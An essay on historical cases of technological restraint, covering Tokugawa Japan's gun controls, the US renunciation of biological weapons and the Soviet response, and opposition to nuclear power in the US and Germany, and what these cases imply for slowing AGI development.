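# Past cases of technological restraint and delay, and what they imply for AGI strategy

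## What counts as technological restraint and how to judge a case

Technological restraint is any decision or constraint that makes people develop, deploy or spread a technology more slowly than its developers could manage. It includes giving up a technology entirely, pauses meant to be temporary (moratoria), and rules or shortages that only slow the work. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, defines restraint more narrowly as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, which would exclude an eight-month pause.

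Cases differ in who accepts the restraint and on what terms. Restraint is unilateral when one state, company or group holds back without a matching commitment from others, as the United States did when it renounced biological weapons in 1969. It is coordinated when several actors accept it together, by treaty, professional agreement or shared rule, as when treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. It is imposed when outsiders make a developer hold back through pressure, denial of supplies, sabotage or force, as the Allied occupation did when it disarmed the Japanese population in 1945.

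A case can change from one kind of restraint to another. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) traces Japan's present gun laws to that occupation order, which the Japanese government at first resisted. When Japan regained its independence in April 1952, it kept the rules as domestic law, and in 1958 it replaced them with a statute that still bans private ownership of firearms in principle. No outside power was forcing Japan to do this by then, so the restraint had changed from imposed to unilateral.

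Much of the recent interest in such cases comes from people worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Some of them want developers to slow down or stop until someone can show how to keep such systems under control. The usual reply is that AI offers too large a competitive advantage for anyone to hold back alone, and that a worldwide ban on a fast-moving technology with both harmful and legitimate uses would be too hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce. Maas thinks this reply may be too pessimistic, though he grants that AI lacks several features that helped in earlier cases. Past cases can also inform the choice of methods. Training and running AI models takes computing power (compute), which depends on physical chips, and governments can try to withhold chips from a rival as they have withheld other supplies.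 An actor who cannot stop a dangerous technology may still be able to make protective technologies arrive first by speeding them up and slowing the dangerous ones, a strategy called differential technological development.

### Four measures

A restraint can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so we judge each case on four separate measures rather than on whether it "worked" overall.

Coverage is the share of actors able to build the technology who are bound by the restraint. A treaty with 150 members has poor coverage if only two states can build the weapon and both stay out. Duration is how long the restraint holds, compared with the time its purpose requires. A few months can be enough if the purpose is to write safety rules. Leakage is forbidden activity that takes place in secret, among outsiders or in a closely related form. Outsiders can affect both coverage and leakage. A capable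 actor that stays out lowers coverage, but it adds leakage only if it starts the forbidden work. A treaty member that cheats adds leakage without changing coverage.

Counterfactual delay is how much later the technology arrived than it would have without the restraint. If it arrived in year T and would otherwise have arrived in year T₀, the delay is T − T₀. Nobody observes T₀, so every figure is an estimate based on some comparison, such as an unrestrained rival or the developers' own schedule. It is easy to give the restraint, or whoever campaigned for it, too much credit. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, measured the effect of protest as 100% minus the probability that the restraint would have come without it. A commenter pointed out that this is a mistake, because an event that happened need not have been certain to happen. If restraint had a 40% chance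 without protest and a 50% chance with it, protest added 10 percentage points, but the post's formula would give 60.

A restraint is strong if it binds nearly every capable actor, lasts as long as its purpose requires, leaks little and demonstrably delays the technology. It is moderate if the delay is real but one or two of the other measures fall short. It is weak if nobody can show a delay, or if coverage, duration and leakage are all poor. Any rating above weak requires a delay because a ban on something that nobody was going to build can score perfectly on the other three measures.

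### Why past cases are hard to count

In a forum comment about his survey of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, Maas put the number of candidate cases at about 160, many of which still needed much more investigation. The examples in his essay vary widely. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton nuclear weapon, some 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, that was never built. States undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, or "death dust". A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early relative of the internet. People in England did not pursue mechanised sawmills for centuries because many wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

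Maas suspects that even a long list of cases of restraint is too short. People remember dangerous weapons that were built and the arms-control agreements that failed to stop them, but abandoned proposals leave little or no public record. Some have been forgotten so completely that nobody now thinks of them as options. Hindsight also leads people to underestimate how often others have held back. When a state gives up a promising technology out of fear, scruple or internal politics, later readers tend to assume that the technology would never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

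The same thin evidence allows the opposite error of seeing restraint where there was none. A technology that nobody built may have been useless, or may have cost more than it was worth. Maas concedes that this seems true of some of his cases, and others on his list look doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to local taste, saying that buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. But the batteries of the period stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, which could explain most of the decline. The flying shuttle, a weaving device, appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for some five thousand years. Most likely nobody had thought of it sooner, which would make it a case of delay but hardly one of restraint.

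AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list from a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter test for its main category. A decision-maker must have had a large incentive to pursue the technology, outweighed by concern about harms that would not soon fall on that decision-maker. Only three investigated cases meet this test: geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts values geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and estimates that challenge trials could have saved 100,000 to a million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic alone. It also has a longer list of plausible cases that it has not yet investigated.

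The two surveys classify Excalibur, a proposed space-based missile defence, differently. Maas lists it among the systems that the United States left alone because of risk and treaty commitments. AI Impacts, without having investigated it, puts it in a separate group of cases where people failed to pursue their own interest for other reasons.

The true number of cases could therefore be higher or lower than 160. Even an exact count would not give the odds of restraint, because that would also require counting the dangerous technologies that people built as soon as they could. Neither survey includes that second count, so the cases have to be examined one at a time.

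### A test case: guns in Tokugawa Japan

Maas's examples of delay by government policy include a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867. English-language writers mostly take the story from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College.

*A Giant Step Back* (Watt 1979) is a review that summarises the book. Portuguese sailors brought two matchlocks, guns that fire when a burning cord touches the powder, to Japan in 1543, during a period of civil war. Japanese smiths copied them quickly and well. By 1575 one side in a battle could field 10,000 gunners, and some twenty years later an invasion force took 40,000 to Korea. Japan then began to give up guns, from 1603 according to Watt and from 1637 according to Kirkus Reviews. The samurai had spent long careers mastering the sword,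 spear and bow, and they objected to peasants who could threaten them after brief training. Japan's rulers made gunmaking a government monopoly and allowed only a tiny output. The use of guns dwindled and eventually stopped. When Commodore Perry's American squadron arrived in 1853, the rulers saw that they could not defend the country with medieval weapons.

Perrin concluded that people can control technology. In a passage reproduced by the Nippon Foundation, he offered Japan's "historical experiment" as a model for a world trying to control nuclear weapons. Watt, a historian, doubted that an oddity from a closed feudal society in a long peace could support such a broad conclusion.

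Japanese historians have since attacked the book's facts as well as its moral. Enomoto, who summarizes their findings in English, reports that they dismiss it as based on neither historical facts nor the archives. The warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi did order peasants to surrender firearms along with other weapons in his Sword Hunt of 1588, but he chiefly wanted to stop them from carrying swords, which marked out the warrior class, and villagers kept their guns. A survey of major parts of the Kumamoto domain (a regional lord's territory) found that peasants had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. Peasants in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 in 1687, when the domain's warriors had 200. After the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, one of the few serious revolts of the period, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 firearms from the remaining rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639.

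Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 firearms in circulation during the period. The samurai did not despise guns. Eight schools of gunnery produced 72 scrolls on marksmanship between 1608 and 1621, and in 1620 the shogun added a ritual salvo to the New Year ceremonies. Conlan (2003) warns that two chronicles prominent in Perrin's book cannot be trusted, and notes that people in the Ryukyu islands were using firearms in the fifteenth century. These problems weaken Perrin's account of how guns reached Japan more than his claim that Japan gave them up.

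The use of guns against people did change. Enomoto recounts that in 1610 the shogunate threatened to annihilate any village whose members took up bows, spears or firearms in a quarrel over land or water. Lords and peasants also kept an informal understanding not to shoot at each other, and villages decided which of their members to trust with a gun. Howell (2009) argues in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* that for much of the period people regarded guns as farm implements, for frightening or killing animals that damaged crops. Guns clearly became weapons again from the 1840s, as fear of masterless samurai and other disorderly groups grew.

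A narrower version of Perrin's claim holds, because the shogunate did restrict gunmaking. From 1607 it tightened its control over the gunsmiths of Nagahama, required them to report sales to the authorities in Edo (now Tokyo), and later paid them stipends whether or not they made guns, so that they would not need unauthorised customers. Smiths at Sakai, another major centre, made 3,883 guns in 1653, but by around 1700 they made at most about 500 a year.

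It is still disputed whether policy or peace caused that fall. In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the blogger lupusyonderboy quotes the scholar Alexander Astroth in partial support of Perrin. Astroth argues that the shogunate deliberately put an end to gunmaking and innovation, and that peace had not made guns irrelevant. "An end" is too strong, because Sakai's smiths kept working into the nineteenth century. Sakai's output also peaked some fifty years after the controls began, which counts against his claim. But the steepest drops came after new edicts, and there was unmet demand for guns, which peace alone does not explain. According to Galindo García, villagers wanted more guns than they could lawfully buy, while the Sakai smiths could not accept private commissions until 1746.

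Japan's gun restrictions rate unevenly on the four measures. Their coverage depends on whether one looks within Japan or across all states able to make guns. Within Japan, the rules applied to every domain in principle, though lords often complied only in token ways. Japan was only one of the states able to make guns, and its rules bound none of the others. The kind of restraint also depends on the level considered. It was unilateral for Japan as a state, but imposed for a regional lord whom the shogun kept from buying arms. The case is strongest on duration, since the restraint lasted nearly 250 years, from 1607 to Perry's arrival.

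Gun controls were widely evaded. *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism (MLIT), describes how the lord of Sendai covertly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn gunmaking, then set up a secret gun works that ran until the nineteenth century. Villagers also bought "hidden guns" outside the licensing system. In the surveys that Galindo García cites, officials counted 2,780 permitted guns in the Owari domain and confiscated 3,080 more, while in Kishū they counted 6,994 and confiscated 8,013.

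There was no counterfactual delay for guns as such, which Japan had in large numbers throughout, but the delay for better guns may have been long. The flintlock, which strikes a spark and needs no burning cord, was known in Japan by 1643, and a Dutch captain presented one to the shogun in 1721, but it never became more than a diplomatic gift or an object of study. Either the controls or the absence of enemies may have caused this. The case is a weak example of abandoning guns and at most a moderate example of slowing their improvement, and it is moderate only if Astroth is broadly right about the cause.

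Even this slowdown depended on Japan's isolation. By 1639 the shogunate had expelled the Portuguese and confined the few remaining foreign traders, and no outside power challenged it militarily for the next two centuries. When foreign powers did, the shogunate was too weak to rearm the country by itself, so it had to let the domains arm themselves. Some of them became too powerful for it to control.

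## The American renunciation of biological weapons and the Soviet response

Unlike Tokugawa Japan, which could restrict guns without worrying about a rival, the United States faced a powerful one when President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. Biological weapons use microbes, or the toxins that living things produce, to kill or disable people, livestock or crops. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, but it was already expanding what became by far the largest programme of its kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. If American restraint caused that expansion, the case is a serious warning against holding back alone.

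### Nixon's decision

The American programme dated from 1943. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects the declassified documents on how it ended. The stocks included more than 200 pounds of anthrax, a bacterium whose spores can kill people who inhale them, and 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. Army researchers had exposed vaccinated volunteers in Utah to Q fever, a bacterial disease. They had also released stand-ins for biological agents in the New York subway and at Washington's National Airport to rehearse an attack on a city.

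Defence Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a policy review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the country's chemical and biological programmes. The Vietnam War had already drawn public attention to them, and Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) also gives weight to television reports from early that year. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the review in May. That summer, the president's science advisers recommended renouncing offensive biological weapons, ending purchases of material for them and destroying the country's stocks. Laird, whose own department ran the programme, wanted to keep only defensive research and enough work to guard against technological surprise.

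Nixon told the public that biological weapons could have massive and uncontrollable consequences. The review also found that they gave the United States no compelling military advantage, since it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson, a former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, had sent him studies arguing that the weapons carried high risks and had little use. Proliferation was also a worry, because germs cost far less than nuclear weapons and poorer states could learn from American advances how to make a weapon of mass destruction they could afford. Nixon saw a political benefit too. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, Nixon's predecessor, could not have achieved it.

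The claim that biological weapons had little use is doubtful. The United States probably gave up a weapon that worked, though one it could do without. In *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, Tucker points out that Nixon ended the programme just as it reached maturity after 25 years, and that the official reasons understated what such weapons could do.

Kissinger issued the decision on 25 November as *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The United States would renounce every kind of biological warfare, including the use of agents meant only to disable, and limit its research to defence. The order still allowed offensive work that researchers needed to design defences. Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970, and the Army destroyed its stocks over the next few years while American and foreign journalists watched. But in 1975 a Senate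 inquiry, the Church Committee, revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had violated the order by keeping 100 grams of anthrax, along with smallpox virus and other agents.

### A treaty without inspections

Nixon's order also supported the aims of a British draft treaty. Earlier negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together, but the British proposed banning biological weapons separately. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the Soviet government opposed this at first but changed its position in 1971. American and Soviet diplomats then settled the final wording. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

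Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. They may still hold dangerous microbes, in types and quantities that they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. To decide whether a flask of anthrax is legal, an inspector would therefore have to establish whether its owners meant to use it for vaccine work or for weapons.

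The treaty does not provide for inspectors. Leitenberg writes that the American and Soviet negotiators deleted two provisions of the British draft, on-site verification and a ban on research, though other historians say that the draft never included on-site verification. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Verification would have been technically difficult even if the negotiators had wanted it. Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test from another country, but no comparable instrument can show from a distance what is growing in a fermenter. The lack of inspections also disadvantaged Washington less than it might have, because Nixon had already given up everything the treaty banned.

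### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

At the end of 1971, just over three months before the signing, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the country's offensive programme. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from scientists who defected or later gave interviews. Leitenberg and the biological weapons expert Raymond Zilinskas drew on many such interviews for their standard history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

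The expansion created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made drugs and vaccines and served as cover for weapons work. The defence, agriculture and health ministries also had their own major facilities. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites in all, plus a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the 2012 history, puts the staff at 65,000. The Federation of American Scientists estimates 25,000 to 32,000, plus about 10,000 in Defence Ministry laboratories. The estimates may differ partly because they include different groups of staff, since about half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes.

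At least seven or eight factories stood ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), drawing on the same history, reports that Soviet scientists also bred anthrax that resisted several antibiotics, and plague bacteria that standard tests could not detect until the disease was advanced. The military had less success turning these strains into weapons. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents along with their delivery systems, but its stockpile still held only genetically unmodified strains. Its bombers could not reach any of the continental United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. The likely targets were therefore in Europe and China.

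In April 1979 anthrax from the programme killed people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB confiscated the hospital records. Western newspapers reported the outbreak in 1980, and American analysts re-examined their satellite images and intercepts from the spring of 1979. According to the National Security Archive, they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. This was good reason for suspicion but not proof. When Soviet physicians presented the meat explanation in the United States in 1988, Meselson and several colleagues found it plausible, though they wanted more evidence.

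Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992. For *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), they interviewed families, read gravestones and worked out where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. They placed 57 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Five patients lived and worked outside the strip but had attended reserve classes at an army base inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further along the same line. The wind blew along that line for most of 2 April, before anyone fell ill, and seldom did so again that month.

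This evidence all but rules out bad meat as the cause and points to a release of spores from Compound 19 on 2 April. The team counted 66 deaths. They started with an official list of 68 names used to compensate families, removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man.

### Admission and the search for verification

The secret began to come out through a defection rather than a treaty procedure, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory, left for Britain in October 1989. According to Leitenberg, American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied its existence. Internal papers in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet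 biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show Soviet leaders debating how to maintain the cover-up.

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted the programme in 1992 under American pressure and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who ran it in their posts. That September Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open its military biological facilities to visits, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Western governments had more success by paying to convert Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites to civilian work, which gave them access to those sites. The three main Defence Ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and nobody outside Russia could say whether offensive work had ended.

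Treaty members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added monitoring and compliance rules. The United States rejected it in July 2001. Wampler reports that the Bush administration doubted the rules could detect cheating and feared they would expose defensive research and commercial secrets. Members did not formally take up verification again until December 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the treaty. In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to use AI to help verify compliance. Neither initiative had produced inspections by the end of 2025.

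### Did American restraint invite the cheating?

Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and within about two years Moscow chose to build a much larger arsenal. The timing suggests, but does not establish, that the renunciation was to blame. With the United States no longer competing, the Soviet Union could hope for a monopoly, and a treaty without inspections made cheating less risky.

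The Soviet programme was much older than the American one. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) traces it to a secret decree of 1928. After the Second World War it drew on captured Japanese research and on the published work of Theodor Rosebury, an American weapons scientist. Some Soviet veterans called Rosebury's writing the main reason for the build-up of the 1950s. Leitenberg adds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work already visible in the American programme before 1969. In August 1967, while that programme was still running, Soviet leaders issued a decree calling for preparations to match it. The former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff found the decree listed in an archive index but could not obtain the text. American weapons work therefore encouraged the Soviet programme long before American restraint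 could have.

By the late 1960s the Soviet programme was struggling. Senior officers thought that nuclear weapons had overtaken it, and Soviet biology was still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false theories the state had protected until 1964. One participant, Igor Domaradskij, later claimed that the military had considered closing the programme.

The Soviet programme recovered because Soviet scientists could offer it a new technology, genetic engineering. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leadership, wanted his country to catch up in the field, which was new enough that Western biologists paused some of their own experiments in 1974. According to Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to use the new techniques for weapons. Colleagues said that he cared little about weapons and wanted money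 and influence for biology. He reportedly said that the Committee would never fund ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. His most useful argument was probably that the Pentagon would soon apply genetic engineering to germs, and an active American programme would have made that easier to believe. Much of this evidence is second-hand, since Pasechnik never saw the memorandum and the official papers on the decision remain secret. But it fits the 1967 decree and, unlike Nixon's order, explains why the Soviets chose genetic engineering.

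Many Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known this was false but did not necessarily tell the people who planned weapons.

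American agencies had given the Soviets false grounds to doubt the renunciation. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence misleading information about chemical and biological research since 1965. After the renunciation in November 1969, they used a double agent to report that a covert offensive programme continued. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Garthoff raised the possibility that such deceptions had backfired.

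Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their 2012 history that the false reports may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the reports had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both can be true, because the reports could have changed how much anthrax the Soviet Union made without changing whether it violated the treaty. Leitenberg also notes that Central Committee papers never mention the American deception, but these papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about 1971. The deception probably strengthened a suspicion that Soviet officials already held.

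The case is a poor test of how a rival responds to restraint it can see and believe, because the United States destroyed its weapons in front of journalists while its own agents told Moscow that it was still making them. It also offered no regular inspections to settle the matter. Moscow formally renounced biological weapons within three years but kept its programme going for two decades. The case does not support the hope that a rival will follow a good example unprompted. It also does not show that keeping the American weapons would have held the Soviet programme back, and the history before 1969 suggests that it would not have.

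It is harder to measure what the United States gained than what it gave up. More than 100 other states signed the treaty in 1972, and Soviet leaders found their violation embarrassing enough to lie about for years. But a ban has limited value if states break it in secret. In 2012 Vladimir Putin listed "genetic" weapons, which the treaty would plainly forbid, among those Russia should develop. Leitenberg notes that Putin never withdrew or clarified the remark.

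### Rating

The American renunciation was a moderate success. Its coverage was poor, since Nixon's order bound only the United States and left the Soviet programme untouched. It has lasted far better. More than half a century later, there is no public evidence that the United States has rebuilt an offensive arsenal, and the only known American breach is the small CIA stock. The order also delayed American work on engineered weapons. Soviet scientists engineered new weapon strains within about two decades, while the United States, which was ahead in genetic engineering, is not known to have done so. Nixon may not deserve all the credit, because public criticism and Laird's lack of interest might have ended the programme anyway.

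The treaty rates lower. It covered many states, including both superpowers, and has no end date, but violations before 1992 were enormous. Iraq, which had signed without ratifying, also built biological weapons in the 1980s. Nobody can show that the treaty delayed the Soviet programme, so it was a weak restraint for its first two decades. It may have done more since then by discouraging other states from starting programmes, but any such delay is a guess because nobody knows how many of them would have wanted these weapons.

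## Nuclear power and solar geoengineering under public opposition

Nuclear power in the United States slowed down without a government order, unlike the germ weapons programme, which President Nixon could end with one order because his own government ran it. No national law forbids new reactors, and the country still gets about a fifth of its electricity from existing ones. Yet apart from two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, begun in 2013, every reactor that American utilities have finished was begun in 1978 or earlier. Solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, has also stalled without a general ban. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), a pair of case studies on the two technologies, Jeffrey Heninger attributes much of the delay to public opposition.

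### How American reactors became too expensive

A nuclear plant splits uranium atoms to boil water, and the steam drives a turbine. It needs very little fuel, so most of the money goes into construction. Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published by AI Impacts, cites a 1973 forecast by the US Atomic Energy Commission that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000.

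A utility needed a federal permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. Opponents could object along the way, often starting locally. In the early 1960s, protests stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco. Residents near Cayuga Lake in New York complained that another plant would heat the lake, and the utility dropped the project in 1972. States could also refuse permission. California passed a law in 1976 that barred new nuclear sites until someone had settled what to do with the waste. The US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counts six reactors that state authorities blocked.

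Safety rules kept changing while companies were building reactors. Experience with working reactors had revealed unforeseen hazards, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator from 1975, responded with stricter requirements. Many builders were poorly prepared for these changes. Construction sometimes began with as little as 10% of the design complete (Koomey and Hultman, 2011, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*). In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Commission issued no operating licences for ten months and required utilities to prepare evacuation plans before it would license a plant.

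According to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, nuclear plants completed in the 1960s took 40–60 months to build, but by the late 1970s construction typically took 150–200 months. Building costs rose from roughly $1,000 to nearly $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity. Heninger compares reactors by when construction began and finds that those started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those started in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

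Delay itself was expensive because a utility pays interest on its loans for years before the plant earns anything. A utility that spent $1 billion evenly over the construction period and borrowed at 10% a year would owe about $1.3 billion on opening day if it finished in five years, but about $2.1 billion if it took fourteen. American utilities faced these delays at a bad time, because interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981 and investor-owned utilities had come to depend on outside capital for 53% of their needs, up from 30% in 1965.

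By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, or 45% of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. At first they cancelled plants they had not started building, but by the early 1980s they were abandoning half-built ones. Unit 1 of the Washington Public Power Supply System was 60% complete, with $2.1 billion invested, when its owners postponed it indefinitely. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote at the time that no electric utility would seriously consider nuclear power.

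### Regulation or a bad market?

The Energy Information Administration asked utilities why they had cancelled nuclear plants, and used state regulators' written decisions for the most expensive cases. Lower forecasts of electricity demand contributed to 52 cancellations, trouble raising money to 44, regulation to 38 and the loss of nuclear power's cost advantage to 18. Most cancellations had more than one cause. The agency concluded that regulation alone was not a sufficient reason to cancel a plant, but that it could make one uneconomic by adding years and costs to the project.

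Heninger gives regulation a larger role. In his account, local protest groups grew into national organisations such as Friends of the Earth. These groups never defeated nuclear power in national politics, even after Three Mile Island, but the regulator kept adding requirements until utilities stopped ordering plants. He does not know whether activists planned this or whether the regulator had no reason to care if anyone built reactors. Regulators have a reason to be cautious even without such a plan because, as AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out, people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but seldom for refusing something that would have gone well.

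Koomey and Hultman think the market did more to slow nuclear power. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year since around 1960, and utilities planned for that growth to continue. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, demand grew by about 3% a year. Utilities normally keep 15–20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour. By 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or above until at least 1984. Coal had also become a stronger competitor. A 1982 government study found that nuclear plants opening in 1995 would be significantly cheaper than coal plants only in New England and the South Atlantic.

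The dates of the cancellations partly support those who blame weak demand. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island. The accident cannot have caused those, but opposition and regulation might have, since both were growing well before 1979. Weak demand also does not explain why utilities cancelled 100 reactors but only 39 coal, oil and gas units in the same years. Reactors were more exposed to weak demand because they took longer to build and cost more, and regulation was one reason for that.

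Other countries offer a better test, because they built similar reactors under different institutions. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compared the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all those ever built. They used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction. They found that costs rose far more in the United States than elsewhere, and concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

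France launched a huge reactor-building programme after the 1973 oil crisis, without a public or parliamentary debate. It had active protesters too, but they had much less success, and by the 2000s reactors supplied almost 80% of the country's electricity. South Korea is the only one of the seven countries where costs fell continuously. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, points out that the Koreans began by importing large, proven reactors and that a single company designs, builds, owns and runs them all. South Korea still faced public pressure. It had planned to get 60% of its electricity from reactors, but stalled at about 30% after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan and a scandal over counterfeit parts.

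Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that overnight costs leave out interest, which increases with delay. They calculated that the French programme had cost €106 billion including interest, compared with the €73 billion that Lovering's team counted. They also noted that the Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear utility and had not been independently audited, and that costs had risen since the 1970s in almost every other country.

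This criticism weakens the claim that reactors need not become more expensive. It weakens the comparison between countries less, because even with the higher French total, costs rose less in France than in the United States. Some American builders also did well under the same federal rules as the rest. St. Lucie 2 in Florida, one of the last reactors of its generation, took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt.

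Utilities would probably have cancelled many of their reactor orders from the early 1970s even without the protests, because the demand they had expected never appeared. Regulation and opposition better explain why the plants that were completed cost so much, and they probably helped deter new orders for decades. The slowdown also reinforced itself, because builders with few plants under construction had little chance to learn how to make them cheaper. But a 1978 law had opened the electricity market to independent producers, whose investors could not pass the cost of a failed reactor on to captive customers, so even a lenient regulator might have struggled to bring investors back to nuclear power.

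### What the restraint cost

Heninger estimates that the United States forgoes $16 billion a year by making reactors too expensive to build. He starts with a nuclear plant whose electricity costs $150 per megawatt-hour, 80% of which is construction. If the plant were built at South Korean prices, which are a quarter of American ones, its electricity would cost $60. He then assumes that nuclear electricity could be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. Replacing coal with nuclear for a fifth of the country's supply, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, would then save $16 billion. Cleaner air would also prevent some 20,000 early deaths a year.

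These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a best guess. They rely on the unaudited Korean costs and assume that reactors would replace coal, which by 2022 supplied only about a fifth of American electricity, so reactors would have to replace all of it. If they replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be close to zero and the lives saved about 2,000 a year. Utilities also earn nothing from the health benefits of cleaner air, which illustrates a doubt AI Impacts raises about its own cases, that the people who could have built the technology might not have captured its value.

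The numbers are firmer for Germany, because it closed working plants. Its anti-nuclear movement began with local resistance to a plant at Wyhl and led to the founding of the Green Party. No one started building a new reactor after 1982. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens decided on a slow phase-out around the turn of the century. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision and extended the plants' lives, which promised their owners about €73 billion in extra profit.

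In March 2011, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant. Mass protests broke out in Germany, and the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections. She suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes, appointed an ethics commission and accepted its advice to close every reactor by 2022. The war in Ukraine delayed the last closures until April 2023.

The economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated what Germany lost by shutting down about half of its reactors. AI Impacts, citing their paper, reports that replacement power cost an extra $1.6 billion a year to produce and did $1.8 billion of damage to the climate. Pollution, much of it from coal plants that ran more than they otherwise would have, caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. Germany gained about $0.2 billion a year by avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents. By comparison, the Japanese government has confirmed one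 death from radiation at Fukushima, although the evacuation killed many more people. The estimates depend on a model of how Germany would have produced electricity with its reactors still running, but the costs exceed the benefit by so much that moderate errors would not change the conclusion that the exit did more harm than it prevented.

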